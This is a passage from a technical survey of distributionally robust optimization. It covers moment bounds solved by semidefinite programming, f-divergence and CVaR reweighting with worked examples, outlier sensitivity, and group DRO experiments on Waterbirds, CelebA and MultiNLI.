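The same parabola gives the worst distribution. The bound is exact only if all the probability lies where q and h are equal, which is at −1/3 and 3. A mean of 0 then requires probability 0.9 at −1/3 and 0.1 at 3. The variance is 0.9 · (1/9) + 0.1 · 9 = 1, as required. This distribution is therefore in the set and reaches 0.10, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives the general result, which Cantelli found in 1928. For each positive v, the highest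 probability of reaching v is 1/(1 + v²), and only one distribution attains it.

The dual has only three unknowns, but it has a constraint for every value of z. A fact about parabolas removes this difficulty. The parabola a + bz + cz² is never negative exactly when the matrix with rows (a, b/2) and (b/2, c) is *positive semidefinite*, which here means that a and c are not negative and ac is at least b²/4. This covers the requirement that q is at least 0 everywhere. The requirement that q is at least 1 from 3 upwards holds if, for some λ ≥ 0,

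q(z) − 1 − λ(z − 3)

is never negative, and for the best parabola λ = 0.6 works. Infinitely many constraints have become two conditions on small matrices.

Minimising a linear function under such conditions is a *semidefinite program*. It is a type of conic program because the permitted matrices form a convex cone, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another permitted matrix. Semidefinite programs are tractable. With 50 uncertain quantities instead of one, the dual has a manageable 1,326 unknowns. *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor, 2007) uses this approach to compute exact bounds on the probability of any region that quadratic inequalities define, given the first two moments.

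Kuhn and colleagues prove that the dual gives an upper bound for every moment set and every loss. Equality requires extra conditions. It holds if, for example, the expected loss never equals minus infinity and the permitted moments form a closed, bounded and convex set that does not lie entirely on the boundary of the set of possible moments.

Duality does not make every loss tractable, though. Checking that a parabola lies above the loss at every point is a robust optimisation problem, and for a neural network it can be as hard as the original one. Moment sets therefore work best when the loss is also restricted. For example, a linear classifier with labels y of 1 or −1 and margin m = y(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d) has hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). Both 0 and 1 − m are linear in the products yx₁, …, yx_d, so if the learner fixes the first two moments of these products, two matrix conditions are enough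 to check that the parabola lies above the loss. The parameters θ also enter these conditions linearly, so a single semidefinite program can find both the best classifier and its worst case.

Nie, Yang and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to polynomial losses. Under general assumptions, the DRO problem becomes a linear problem over cones of moments and of non-negative polynomials. Since these cones are hard to handle directly, they solve a sequence of simpler relaxations, which converges under certain conditions.

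### Whether the worst case is plausible

For a normal distribution, the probability of reaching 3 is about 0.00135, so the moment bound of 0.10 is about 74 times as high. The distribution that attains this bound takes only two values, −1/3 and 3. For a quantity that varies continuously, a single observation of any other value would rule this distribution out, but it stays in the moment set however much data the learner collects. De Klerk and colleagues say such distributions are why many people consider these methods too pessimistic.

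Smooth distributions can come close to the same bound, which weakens this objection. Suppose about 91% of a population has values near −0.31 and the other 9% has values near 3.2, with each group normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The overall mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1, and the probability of reaching 3 is about 0.086. A small subgroup with much higher values is plausible, and a learner might need to guard against one after a shift. The two-point distribution is best read as an idealised version of this case. Whether to exclude it depends on what the learner knows about the population.

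One way to exclude it is to assume that the distribution is *unimodal*, meaning that its density rises up to some point and falls after it. Ion and colleagues prove that this assumption multiplies the bound by 4/9 when v is at least about 1.29. Their formulas give the following values for v = 3, with the normal distribution for comparison.

| Assumption besides mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Highest probability of reaching 3 |
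|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| Symmetric | 0.056 |
| Single peak | 0.044 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.025 |
| Normal | 0.00135 |

Requiring a single peak still permits odd distributions. The one that attains 0.044 puts 87% of its probability exactly at −1/3 and spreads the rest evenly between −1/3 and 4.67. The assumption stays tractable because every single-peaked distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions, each running from the peak to some other point. The adversary only has to choose where they end, which is another moment problem. *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* (2014) proves that, in several dimensions too, a semidefinite program can compute the exact worst-case probability that a random vector falls outside a polytope.

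In many dimensions, however, the usual definition of a single peak excludes very little. Hanasusanto and colleagues describe the adversary's distribution as a mixture of basic distributions, each lying on a line segment that starts at the peak. In d dimensions, the first fraction t of each segment carries tᵈ of that basic distribution's probability, so with 100 dimensions more than 99.99% lies in the last tenth. The adversary can therefore come close to placing all the probability at a single point, which it could do exactly without the assumption.

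### Polynomial densities

De Klerk and colleagues rule out such concentrated distributions more directly. They let the adversary multiply a reference density, such as a uniform one, by a polynomial of limited degree. The polynomial must be a sum of squares, which keeps the density from being negative, and the total probability must be 1. A polynomial of low degree cannot rise and fall sharply, so the adversary cannot gather all the probability at a few points. If the loss is also a polynomial, the expected loss is linear in the coefficients the adversary chooses, and the sum-of-squares condition is again a condition on a positive semidefinite matrix. The inner problem is therefore exactly a semidefinite program, and known moments only add linear equations.

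In one experiment, De Klerk and colleagues consider an investor who puts 75% of a sum in one asset and 25% in another. The final value lies between 0.775 and 1.225 times the sum invested, with an average of 1. They compute an upper bound on the probability that it is 0.9 or less. Without a condition on the density, the bound is 0.69, reached by a distribution that puts 69% of the probability exactly at 0.9 and the rest at the maximum. With a uniform reference density, the bound is 0.39 for polynomials of degree 2 and 0.61 for degree 24. As the degree grows, the bound approaches 0.69, the value for the full moment set, so the learner can control how cautious the bound is by choosing the degree.

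The effect is much larger in the insurance example. An insurer faces two random losses and wants to know the probability that their sum reaches a critical level. If the adversary must match each loss's mean and variance, the worst-case probability is 0.0615. With polynomials of degree 10 and a reference density that treats the losses as independent and lognormal, it falls to 0.0021.

Much of this reduction comes from the reference density. When the losses are independent, the probability is 0.0017, so the adversary has hardly been able to make them occur together. Yet an insurer would fear joint losses most, for example when a storm damages both houses and cars. With an exponential reference density and the same degree, the bound is 0.0104, about five times as high. Requiring a density of the chosen form shrinks the original moment set, so the reduced bound is a guarantee only if the true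 distribution has such a density. De Klerk and colleagues themselves ask whether the class is rich enough to contain every "reasonable" distribution.

The method also cannot handle losses made of several polynomial pieces whose boundaries depend on the decision, such as the hinge loss. For n uncertain quantities and degree 2r, the matrix has (n + r)!/(n! r!) rows, which is 91 for two assets at degree 24 but 53,130 for 20 quantities at degree 10. A heuristic that needs less computation solves the problem at a low degree, takes the resulting worst density as the new reference and repeats. In the investment example, two rounds at degree 12 gave 0.60, almost the same as the 0.61 from degree 24, with matrices of only 28 rows. Other runs failed because of numerical instability, even with two assets.

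## Shifts that only reweight the training data

One way to limit the adversary is to keep every training point fixed and restrict how much its weight can change. This suits shifts that change only the proportions of cases already in the data. It also gives one of the easiest inner problems in DRO, because duality reduces choosing n weights to choosing two numbers. But the adversary cannot introduce cases missing from the data, and it gives more weight to the points with the highest losses, which are sometimes data errors.

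### Measuring a shift by its density ratios

Write rᵢ for the density ratio of training point i, so that its new weight is rᵢ/n. The ratios are never negative, and their average is 1. An *f-divergence* measures the size of a shift by applying a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to each ratio and taking the average:

D = (1/n) · [f(r₁) + … + f(rₙ)].

If nothing shifts, every ratio is 1 and D is 0. An *f-divergence ball* is the set of all distributions for which D is at most the radius ρ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition that the adversary can reweight the sample only up to a limit.

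The function f sets the penalty for each change. The *chi-square divergence* uses f(t) = (t − 1)², though some papers halve it, so the same radius can define different balls in different papers. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* uses f(t) = t ln t − t + 1. For ratios near 1, the KL penalty is about half the chi-square penalty. For a ratio of 10, it is about 14 instead of 81, so a KL ball allows more room for a few very large increases.

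*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, replaces the gradual penalty on the ratio with a cap of 1/α. The adversary gives the maximum ratio to the points with the highest losses until it has assigned all the probability. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest losses.

### From n weights to two numbers

The adversary wants to maximise the average of rᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on point i. The ratios must average 1, and the average of f(rᵢ) must not exceed ρ. To derive the dual, we replace these two constraints with prices, η for probability and λ ≥ 0 for divergence, and add them to the objective:

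(1/n) Σ rᵢℓᵢ + η · [1 − (1/n) Σ rᵢ] + λ · [ρ − (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ)].

For any permitted shift, the first bracket is zero and the second is not negative, so this expression is at least as large as the expected loss. Its maximum over all non-negative ratios is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, whatever the prices. Collecting the terms that contain rᵢ gives

η + λρ + (1/n) Σ [rᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) − λf(rᵢ)].

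Each ratio now appears in only one term, so the adversary can choose each of them separately. Let f\*(s) be the highest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0, a function known as the *convex conjugate* of f. The maximum of the i-th term is then λf\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), and the lowest upper bound is

the minimum over η and λ ≥ 0 of: η + λρ + (1/n) Σ λf\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

This minimum equals the worst case whenever ρ is positive, because the inner problem is convex and keeping every ratio at 1 stays strictly within the adversary's budget, which satisfies a standard requirement known as Slater's condition. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives this proof for a finite number of outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues prove the result for continuous nominal distributions under mild conditions. In that case the adversary chooses a ratio for each of infinitely many points,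 but the dual still has only two unknowns, η and λ.

The outer problem becomes simpler too. The function f\* is convex, and it never decreases because t cannot be negative. If the loss is convex in θ, the dual objective is therefore convex in θ, η and λ together, and the learner can minimise over all three at once. A linear model with 1,000 parameters then gives a convex problem with 1,002 unknowns and no adversary. For a neural network, the inner problem is just as easy, but the outer one remains non-convex.

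For the chi-square divergence, the adversary's best ratio is 1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/(2λ), or zero if that number is negative. Take the four training points with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, and a radius of 0.5. The best prices are η = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, which give ratios of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.2. After division by four, the weights are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55, and the expected loss is

0.02 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 1.10 = 1.3,

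compared with 0.8 at equal weights.

For CVaR, only one unknown remains. The worst case is the minimum over η of

η + (1/α) · (1/n) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − η).

With α = 0.5 and η = 0.6, this is 0.6 + 2 · (1.4/4) = 1.3, the average of the two highest losses. For the KL divergence, the conjugate is eˢ − 1, and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ).

| Adversary's limit | Density ratios of the four points | Worst-case loss |
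|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 2.2 | 1.30 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1.30 |
| KL, radius 0.31 (λ = 1) | 0.41, 0.50, 0.61, 2.48 | 1.40 |

The first two values agree only by coincidence. The chi-square adversary uses a ratio of 2.2, which exceeds the CVaR cap, and the CVaR adversary's shift has a chi-square divergence of 1, twice the permitted radius. In training, CVaR puts no weight on the two easiest points, while the chi-square set keeps some weight on them.

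### The mean plus a variance term

The chi-square result has a simple closed form:

worst case = mean loss + √(ρ · variance of the losses).

The four losses have a variance of 0.5, so this gives 0.8 + √(0.5 · 0.5) = 1.3. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) derives the formula by writing each ratio as 1 + uᵢ, where the uᵢ average zero and their squares average at most ρ. The adversary's gain over the mean loss is the average of uᵢ times the deviation of ℓᵢ from the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gain is at most √ρ times the standard deviation, and the adversary reaches this bound by making each uᵢ proportional to the deviation.

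The formula fails when this choice would make a ratio negative. The point with the lowest loss is the first to reach zero, so the formula is exact as long as

ρ ≤ variance / (mean loss − lowest loss)².

In the example, the limit is 0.5/0.36, or about 1.39. At a radius of 2, the formula gives 1.8, but only by assigning the first point a ratio of −0.2. Ratios cannot be negative, so an adversary can actually reach only about 1.796. The formula is always an upper bound, so a guarantee based on it still holds, but the bound becomes very loose at large radii. At a radius of 8 it is 2.8, although no reweighting can raise the average above the largest loss, 2.0.

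Negative weights do more harm in training. At a radius of 2, raising the loss on the first point from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the formula from 1.800 to 1.796, so a learner who minimised the formula directly would benefit from doing worse on that point. For this reason, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation may not be convex in θ even when the loss is. The true worst case is still convex when the loss is, because it is a maximum over averages with non-negative weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Duchi and Namkoong therefore propose DRO as a tractable substitute for penalising the variance.

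They aim to protect against sampling error, so their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For example, with 10,000 examples and a variance of 0.5, a radius of 6/n adds only about 0.017 to the mean loss. A learner who expects the population to change needs a radius that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

One way to choose this radius is to decide how small a group the model should protect. A group that makes up a share α of the population has a chi-square divergence of 1/α − 1 from the whole. A radius of 9 therefore covers every group with at least a tenth of the population, even if nobody has identified the groups. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this kind with a radius of (1/α − 1)², which would be 81 here and is larger than necessary. CVaR with α = 0.1 covers the same groups and is at least as tight as the chi-square set of radius 9, because that set contains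 every shift the CVaR cap permits.

### Training on large datasets

Each training step of ERM takes little compute, even on a large dataset, because the average loss on a small random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole dataset. In DRO, the weight of each point depends on the losses of all the others, so an exact step requires a pass over the full dataset.

Solving the inner problem within each batch underestimates the worst case. Suppose a batch consists of two independent draws from the four points, and the learner uses CVaR over the worst half. The batch value is then the larger of the two losses, which averages 1.15 instead of the correct 1.3. With a batch of one, the adversary cannot reweight anything, so the method reduces to ERM. Batch training is an inner approximation because the adversary can increase the weight only of points in the batch, and no density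 ratio can exceed the batch size.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound this error. For CVaR with batches of size b, it is at most of order 1/√(αb) times the largest possible loss. For a chi-square penalty, it shrinks faster, like 1/b. With convex losses, the number of gradient computations their methods need to reach a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the training set. In experiments with linear models on digit images and ImageNet photographs, the methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full passes over the data, and the batch error was already negligible with batches of about 10. The error may not be negligible for very small groups, because when α is 0.01, CVaR permits ratios up to 100, but a batch of 10 permits only 10.

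Levy and colleagues also test a correction that occasionally draws a much larger batch and uses it to estimate the error of the small ones. This nearly removes the bias with little extra computation on average, but it makes the gradients noisier. In their experiments, plain batches with a well-chosen size and learning rate worked better.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) replaces the KL radius with a KL penalty of strength 1/β, which makes the worst-case weight of example i proportional to exp(βℓᵢ). The algorithm stores the most recent loss of every training example. At each step, it samples a batch with probabilities proportional to the exponential weights computed from the stored losses, takes an ordinary gradient step, and records the new losses of the examples in the batch. Compared with ERM, it only needs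 to store one extra number per example and recalculate the probabilities.

The stored losses are out of date for examples that the algorithm has not drawn recently. An optional correction for this multiplies each example's gradient by exp(β · (new loss − stored loss)), within limits that keep training stable. Fidon and colleagues prove that, without this correction, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the robust objective is close to zero, provided the network is large enough and the learning rate small enough. They also show that an example's probability rises with its own loss and never rises when another example's loss does. The method is therefore a principled form of *hard example mining*, the common practice of training more often on examples the model gets wrong.

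### Inputs that the data do not contain

For KL and chi-square, f(t) grows faster than any multiple of t, so the divergence is infinite for any shift that puts weight where the nominal distribution has none. *Drago* (2024), which presents a faster training algorithm for sets defined by such divergences, makes this part of the definition. The adversary therefore cannot add images from a type of scanner that the training hospitals did not own, however large the radius.

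The restriction also affects cases that are rare in the training data. If two of 10,000 medical records come from patients with a certain disease, the adversary can increase the weight of those two records, but it cannot add records from other patients with the disease. A flexible model may memorise the two. When the loss is classification error, training against an adversary that reweights examples freely can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

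The guarantee also has a technical problem when the inputs are continuous. A new sample from the same distribution will almost certainly contain no exact copy of a training point, so the true distribution lies outside every KL or chi-square ball around the training sample. A useful guarantee has to concern the ball around the true training distribution and use the sample only to estimate the worst case in that ball. Levy and colleagues cite a result that this estimate requires on the order of ρ²d/ε² examples for a chi-square ball, where ρ is the radius, d is the number of parameters and ε is the desired accuracy. Doubling the radius therefore requires about four times as much data.

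Some f-divergences allow the support to change. The *total variation distance*, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because its f grows only linearly, the adversary can move a share ρ of the probability to points that never occurred in training. The worst case then depends on the highest loss anywhere in the input space, which may be infinite or hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation avoids this problem by forbidding new points.

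### Outliers and wrong labels

Suppose the fourth training point, with its loss of 2.0, has the wrong label. ERM gives it 25% of the total weight, CVaR over the worst half gives it 50%, and the chi-square set in the table gives it 55%. The weight on wrong labels can increase more in larger datasets. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up half of the worst tenth of the data, so CVaR with α = 0.1 gives them 50% of the total weight.

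Zhai and colleagues observed this kind of failure on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. But their training losses fell steadily, which suggests the optimisation itself was working.

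To test whether outliers were to blame, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. This evidence is limited because the procedure also removes examples that are correct but difficult, which may be the cases DRO should protect. *Contextures* (2025) revisits the experiment and acknowledges that not all of the removed examples are outliers. A second test, which flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset, avoids this problem. ERM became only slightly worse, but both DRO methods deteriorated sharply.

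Blanchet and colleagues attribute the opposition between robust statistics and DRO to timing. Robust statistics tries to undo contamination that happened before the learner chose a model, while DRO prepares the learner for a shift that happens afterwards. But the learner can't tell from a high loss alone whether a point is an error or a member of a neglected group.

### Remedies for outliers and what they cost

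Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With ε = 0.25, it drops the fourth of the four points, and the chi-square worst case at radius 0.5 falls from 1.3 to about 0.52. On COMPAS, DORO was more accurate and more stable than ordinary DRO.

If the fourth point represents a real minority, however, that minority has lost its protection. The user has to choose ε without knowing the true share of errors. Too low a value leaves errors in the data, and too high a value can remove an entire small group. Filtering can also destroy convexity, because choosing which points to discard means taking a minimum over many candidate datasets, and a minimum of convex functions is generally not convex. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of DRO, and the resulting problem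 is infinite-dimensional and cannot be solved directly.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that f-divergence sets may be the wrong starting point because they can amplify outliers. They treat errors in the training data and later shifts as separate problems, and describe the shifts with a Wasserstein set, in which points move instead of changing weight. They use a method from robust statistics to estimate, from the corrupted data, the averages that training needs. If an adversary has replaced a share ε of the examples, the error in the robust objective is at most of order √ε. The method runs in polynomial time, but it requires a convex loss that has a bounded slope and depends on the inputs through a single weighted sum, so it can't be used to train a whole neural network.

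A different set, which relaxes the fixed support, lets the adversary replace a share ε of the nominal distribution with anything at all. This is *Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, and its worst case is

(1 − ε) · mean loss + ε · highest possible loss.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) presents Huber contamination alongside CVaR and total variation. Huber contamination adds high-loss cases, CVaR deletes low-loss ones, and total variation allows both. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the highest possible loss is 2.0. The worst-case average loss for the four points is then 1.1 under Huber contamination, 1.0 under CVaR, which deletes the lowest-loss quarter, and 1.25 under total variation. If some unseen input has a loss of 10, the Huber value rises to 3.1, and if losses have no upper limit, it is infinite.

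To keep the worst case finite, Chen and colleagues restrict the adversary to a *bulk set*, a region that contains most of the training distribution. They use one part of the data to choose the region's shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and another to set its size. For common losses, the highest loss in the region then has a simple formula, and the outer problem becomes a tractable linear or second-order cone program. An outlier in the training data has no more weight in the mean than any other point, and the second term depends on the region, not on individual points. In tests on inventory control, house prices and text classification, Chen and colleagues report that their method performs better on new data and takes less time to solve than standard DRO methods.

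The method needs separate data for the bulk set. Just setting the set's size takes about 740 examples to be 95% confident that it contains at least 95% of the distribution, and about 18,400 to raise that share to 99%. Outside the bulk set, the guarantee relies on an assumption about how quickly extreme losses become rare. The adversary can now produce unobserved inputs, but only where inputs are likely to fall, judging from the training data.

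## Shifts in the proportions of groups or inputs

Training a classifier against an adversary who can reweight every example separately helps little. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error under such an adversary. The paper instead requires the adversary to raise or lower the weights of whole groups of examples together. This covers group shift, where the user chooses the groups; covariate shift, where each possible input is a group; and label shift, where each label is a group.

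### Why free reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0, and the adversary may choose any distribution in an f-divergence ball. All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by treating them differently. It can replace the density ratios of the mistakes with their average, and do the same for the correct answers. This leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. Some worst distribution therefore has only two ratios, r₁ for mistakes and r₀ for correct answers. If the classifier's error rate is p, the worst-case error is p·r₁, subject to

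p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ = 1 and p·f(r₁) + (1 − p)·f(r₀) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, p. Hu and colleagues show that it rises with p until it reaches 100% and then stays there. For the chi-square divergence with radius ρ, it equals p + √(ρp(1 − p)) up to that point. At a radius of 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 31%, 20% becomes 48%, and two thirds or more becomes 100%. It follows that worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, apart from ties at 100% (their Theorem 1). This holds for every class of models, and for the training sample as well as the true distribution.

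Ranking classifiers by worst-case error can lead a robust learner to choose one that fails an entire minority. Suppose classifier A misclassifies every member of a minority that makes up 10% of patients, and no one else, while classifier B misclassifies 11% of patients in every group. At radius 0.5, the worst-case error is 31% for A and 33% for B, so the robust learner picks A.

In practice, learners minimise a smoother *surrogate loss* in place of the error rate, which jumps as the parameters change. Theorem 2 covers the common ones, including the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. It assumes that f is differentiable, that the learner knows the true training distribution, and that the learner may use any measurable function as a model. Under these assumptions, robust training leads to the *Bayes classifier*, which predicts the most probable label for each input under the training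 distribution. More precisely, every robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever the worst distribution puts weight, and at least one agrees with it on almost all training inputs.

Theorem 3 does not assume an unlimited model class or unlimited data. It shows that if robust training settles at some θ where the gradient is zero, ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle at the same θ. The slope of the steeper loss is the original slope times a factor that never decreases as the loss grows. For example, let m be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), with slope −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A KL adversary with λ = 1 weights each point in proportion to e to the power of its loss, which is 1 + e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying the slope by this weight gives −e⁻ᵐ, the slope of the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ. Robust logistic regression is then ordinary training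 with the exponential loss. At a margin of −5, perhaps because of a wrong label, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148.

Theorem 3 is weaker than the other two because, with a limited model class, the steeper loss can produce a different classifier from the original loss. But the steeper loss is still a surrogate for the error rate on the training distribution, and any difference between the classifiers comes from its greater sensitivity to points with high losses. The DRO guarantee still holds, but the theorems show that ordinary training already provides it for classification error. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, robust training can still lower the worst-case loss, though outliers remain a problem.

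### Letting only the weights of groups change

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to choose each ratio separately. In their alternative, the user sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary picks one density ratio per group. Write R_g for the average loss in group g, R for the overall average, and V for the variance of the group averages, weighted by group size. For the chi-square divergence, the adversary's best ratios are

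w_g = 1 + √(ρ/V) · (R_g − R),

and the worst-case loss is R + √(ρV), provided none of the ratios is negative. For KL, w_g is proportional to exp(R_g/γ), and a binary search finds the γ that uses up the radius. Both calculations take negligible time compared with computing the gradients.

The formula is the earlier mean-plus-variance result with groups in place of points. For the two classifiers above, the worst-case error of A is still 31%, but that of B is only 11% because B does equally well in both groups, so the learner now picks B.

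The result depends on the groups, however. The table shows how an adversary with a chi-square radius of 0.5 reweights the four training points, which have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0.

| Groups | Group averages | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four points together | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| {0.2, 2.0} and {0.4, 0.6} | 1.1 and 0.5 | 1.01 |
| {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 2.0} | 0.4 and 1.2 | 1.08 |
| {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 2.0} | 0.3 and 1.3 | 1.15 |
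| Each point separately | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 | 1.30 |

Suppose the learner could switch to a model with a loss of 1.1 on every point. It would keep its present model with the groups in the second row but switch with those in the fourth. When groups mix easy and hard cases, the worst-case loss understates the loss on the hard ones, because the adversary cannot raise their weight without also raising the weight of the easy ones.

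Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups, which may be based on label, subcategory (such as influenza types A, B and C), or the time and place of collection. They tested the method with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. On the census dataset Adult, with the labels as groups, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Free reweighting gave almost the same result, 15.4% and 30.4%. The group restriction lowered the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%.

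Free reweighting had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all 12 combinations of dataset and grouping. The group-restricted method had the lowest worst-case error in 11 of them. The exception was a set of satellite images, where ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and worst-case error did not improve. The tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so they show that the method achieves its own objective, but not how well it does when the user has guessed the groups wrong.

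### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, remove the radius and let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The expected loss is linear in the group proportions, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one group:

worst case = the highest of the group averages R₁, …, R_m.

Researchers call training against this worst case *group DRO*. The worst case for the four points is 1.1 if the groups are {0.2, 2.0} and {0.4, 0.6}, and 1.3 if they are {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 2.0}.

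Each group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments combines a label with an attribute that happens to correlate with it in the training data. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so this group hardly affects the average loss. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

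The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, which starts out equal. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws a group at random, and an example from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
3. It takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

With two groups at 0.5 each and η = 0.1, an example with a loss of 2.0 raises its group's weight to 0.55. Groups with persistently high losses therefore come to dominate training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on the group with the highest recent loss at each step, was unstable. For convex losses, they prove that averaging the models from T steps gives a worst-case loss within order 1/√T of the best possible. The bound grows with the number of groups. Training takes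 less than 5% longer than with ERM.

None of this helps much if the network can fit the training data perfectly. When every training loss is close to zero, so is every group average, and the adversary can barely raise the loss by changing the group weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) includes a proof of this kind for linear classifiers, in which the training loss goes to zero even though the weights on the training examples change during training. Sagawa and colleagues address the problem with strong *regularisation*, using either a penalty on large parameters up to 10,000 times the usual one or *early stopping*, which ends training before the network has memorised the data. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

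| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

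Regularisation makes ERM worse on the image datasets because a network that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy on the smallest group first. Group DRO instead loses some accuracy on the other groups, and with early stopping its average accuracy was 1 to 3 points below that of ERM.

Models also overfit small groups more. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's average loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tune. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

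The groups need not be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, giving 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. This was a fairly easy test because the lipstick label overlaps heavily with sex.

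### Simpler balancing methods

Even if unequal group sizes cause the problem, balancing the groups and training as usual may not match group DRO. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights produces the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size is a heuristic. In their tests, it came within 6 points of group DRO on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

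Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made a broader comparison on these three datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, and 78.4% for sampling the groups equally often. On Waterbirds, cutting the groups down leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet it gave the best result, 89.1%, and was about seven times faster than group DRO. Nearly all of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it was more than 8 points ahead of every other method.

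ERM averaged 73.5% in the same comparison and reached 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues reported as their best ERM result. Part of group DRO's original advantage may therefore have come from less thorough tuning of the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO's score fell by 14.9 points.

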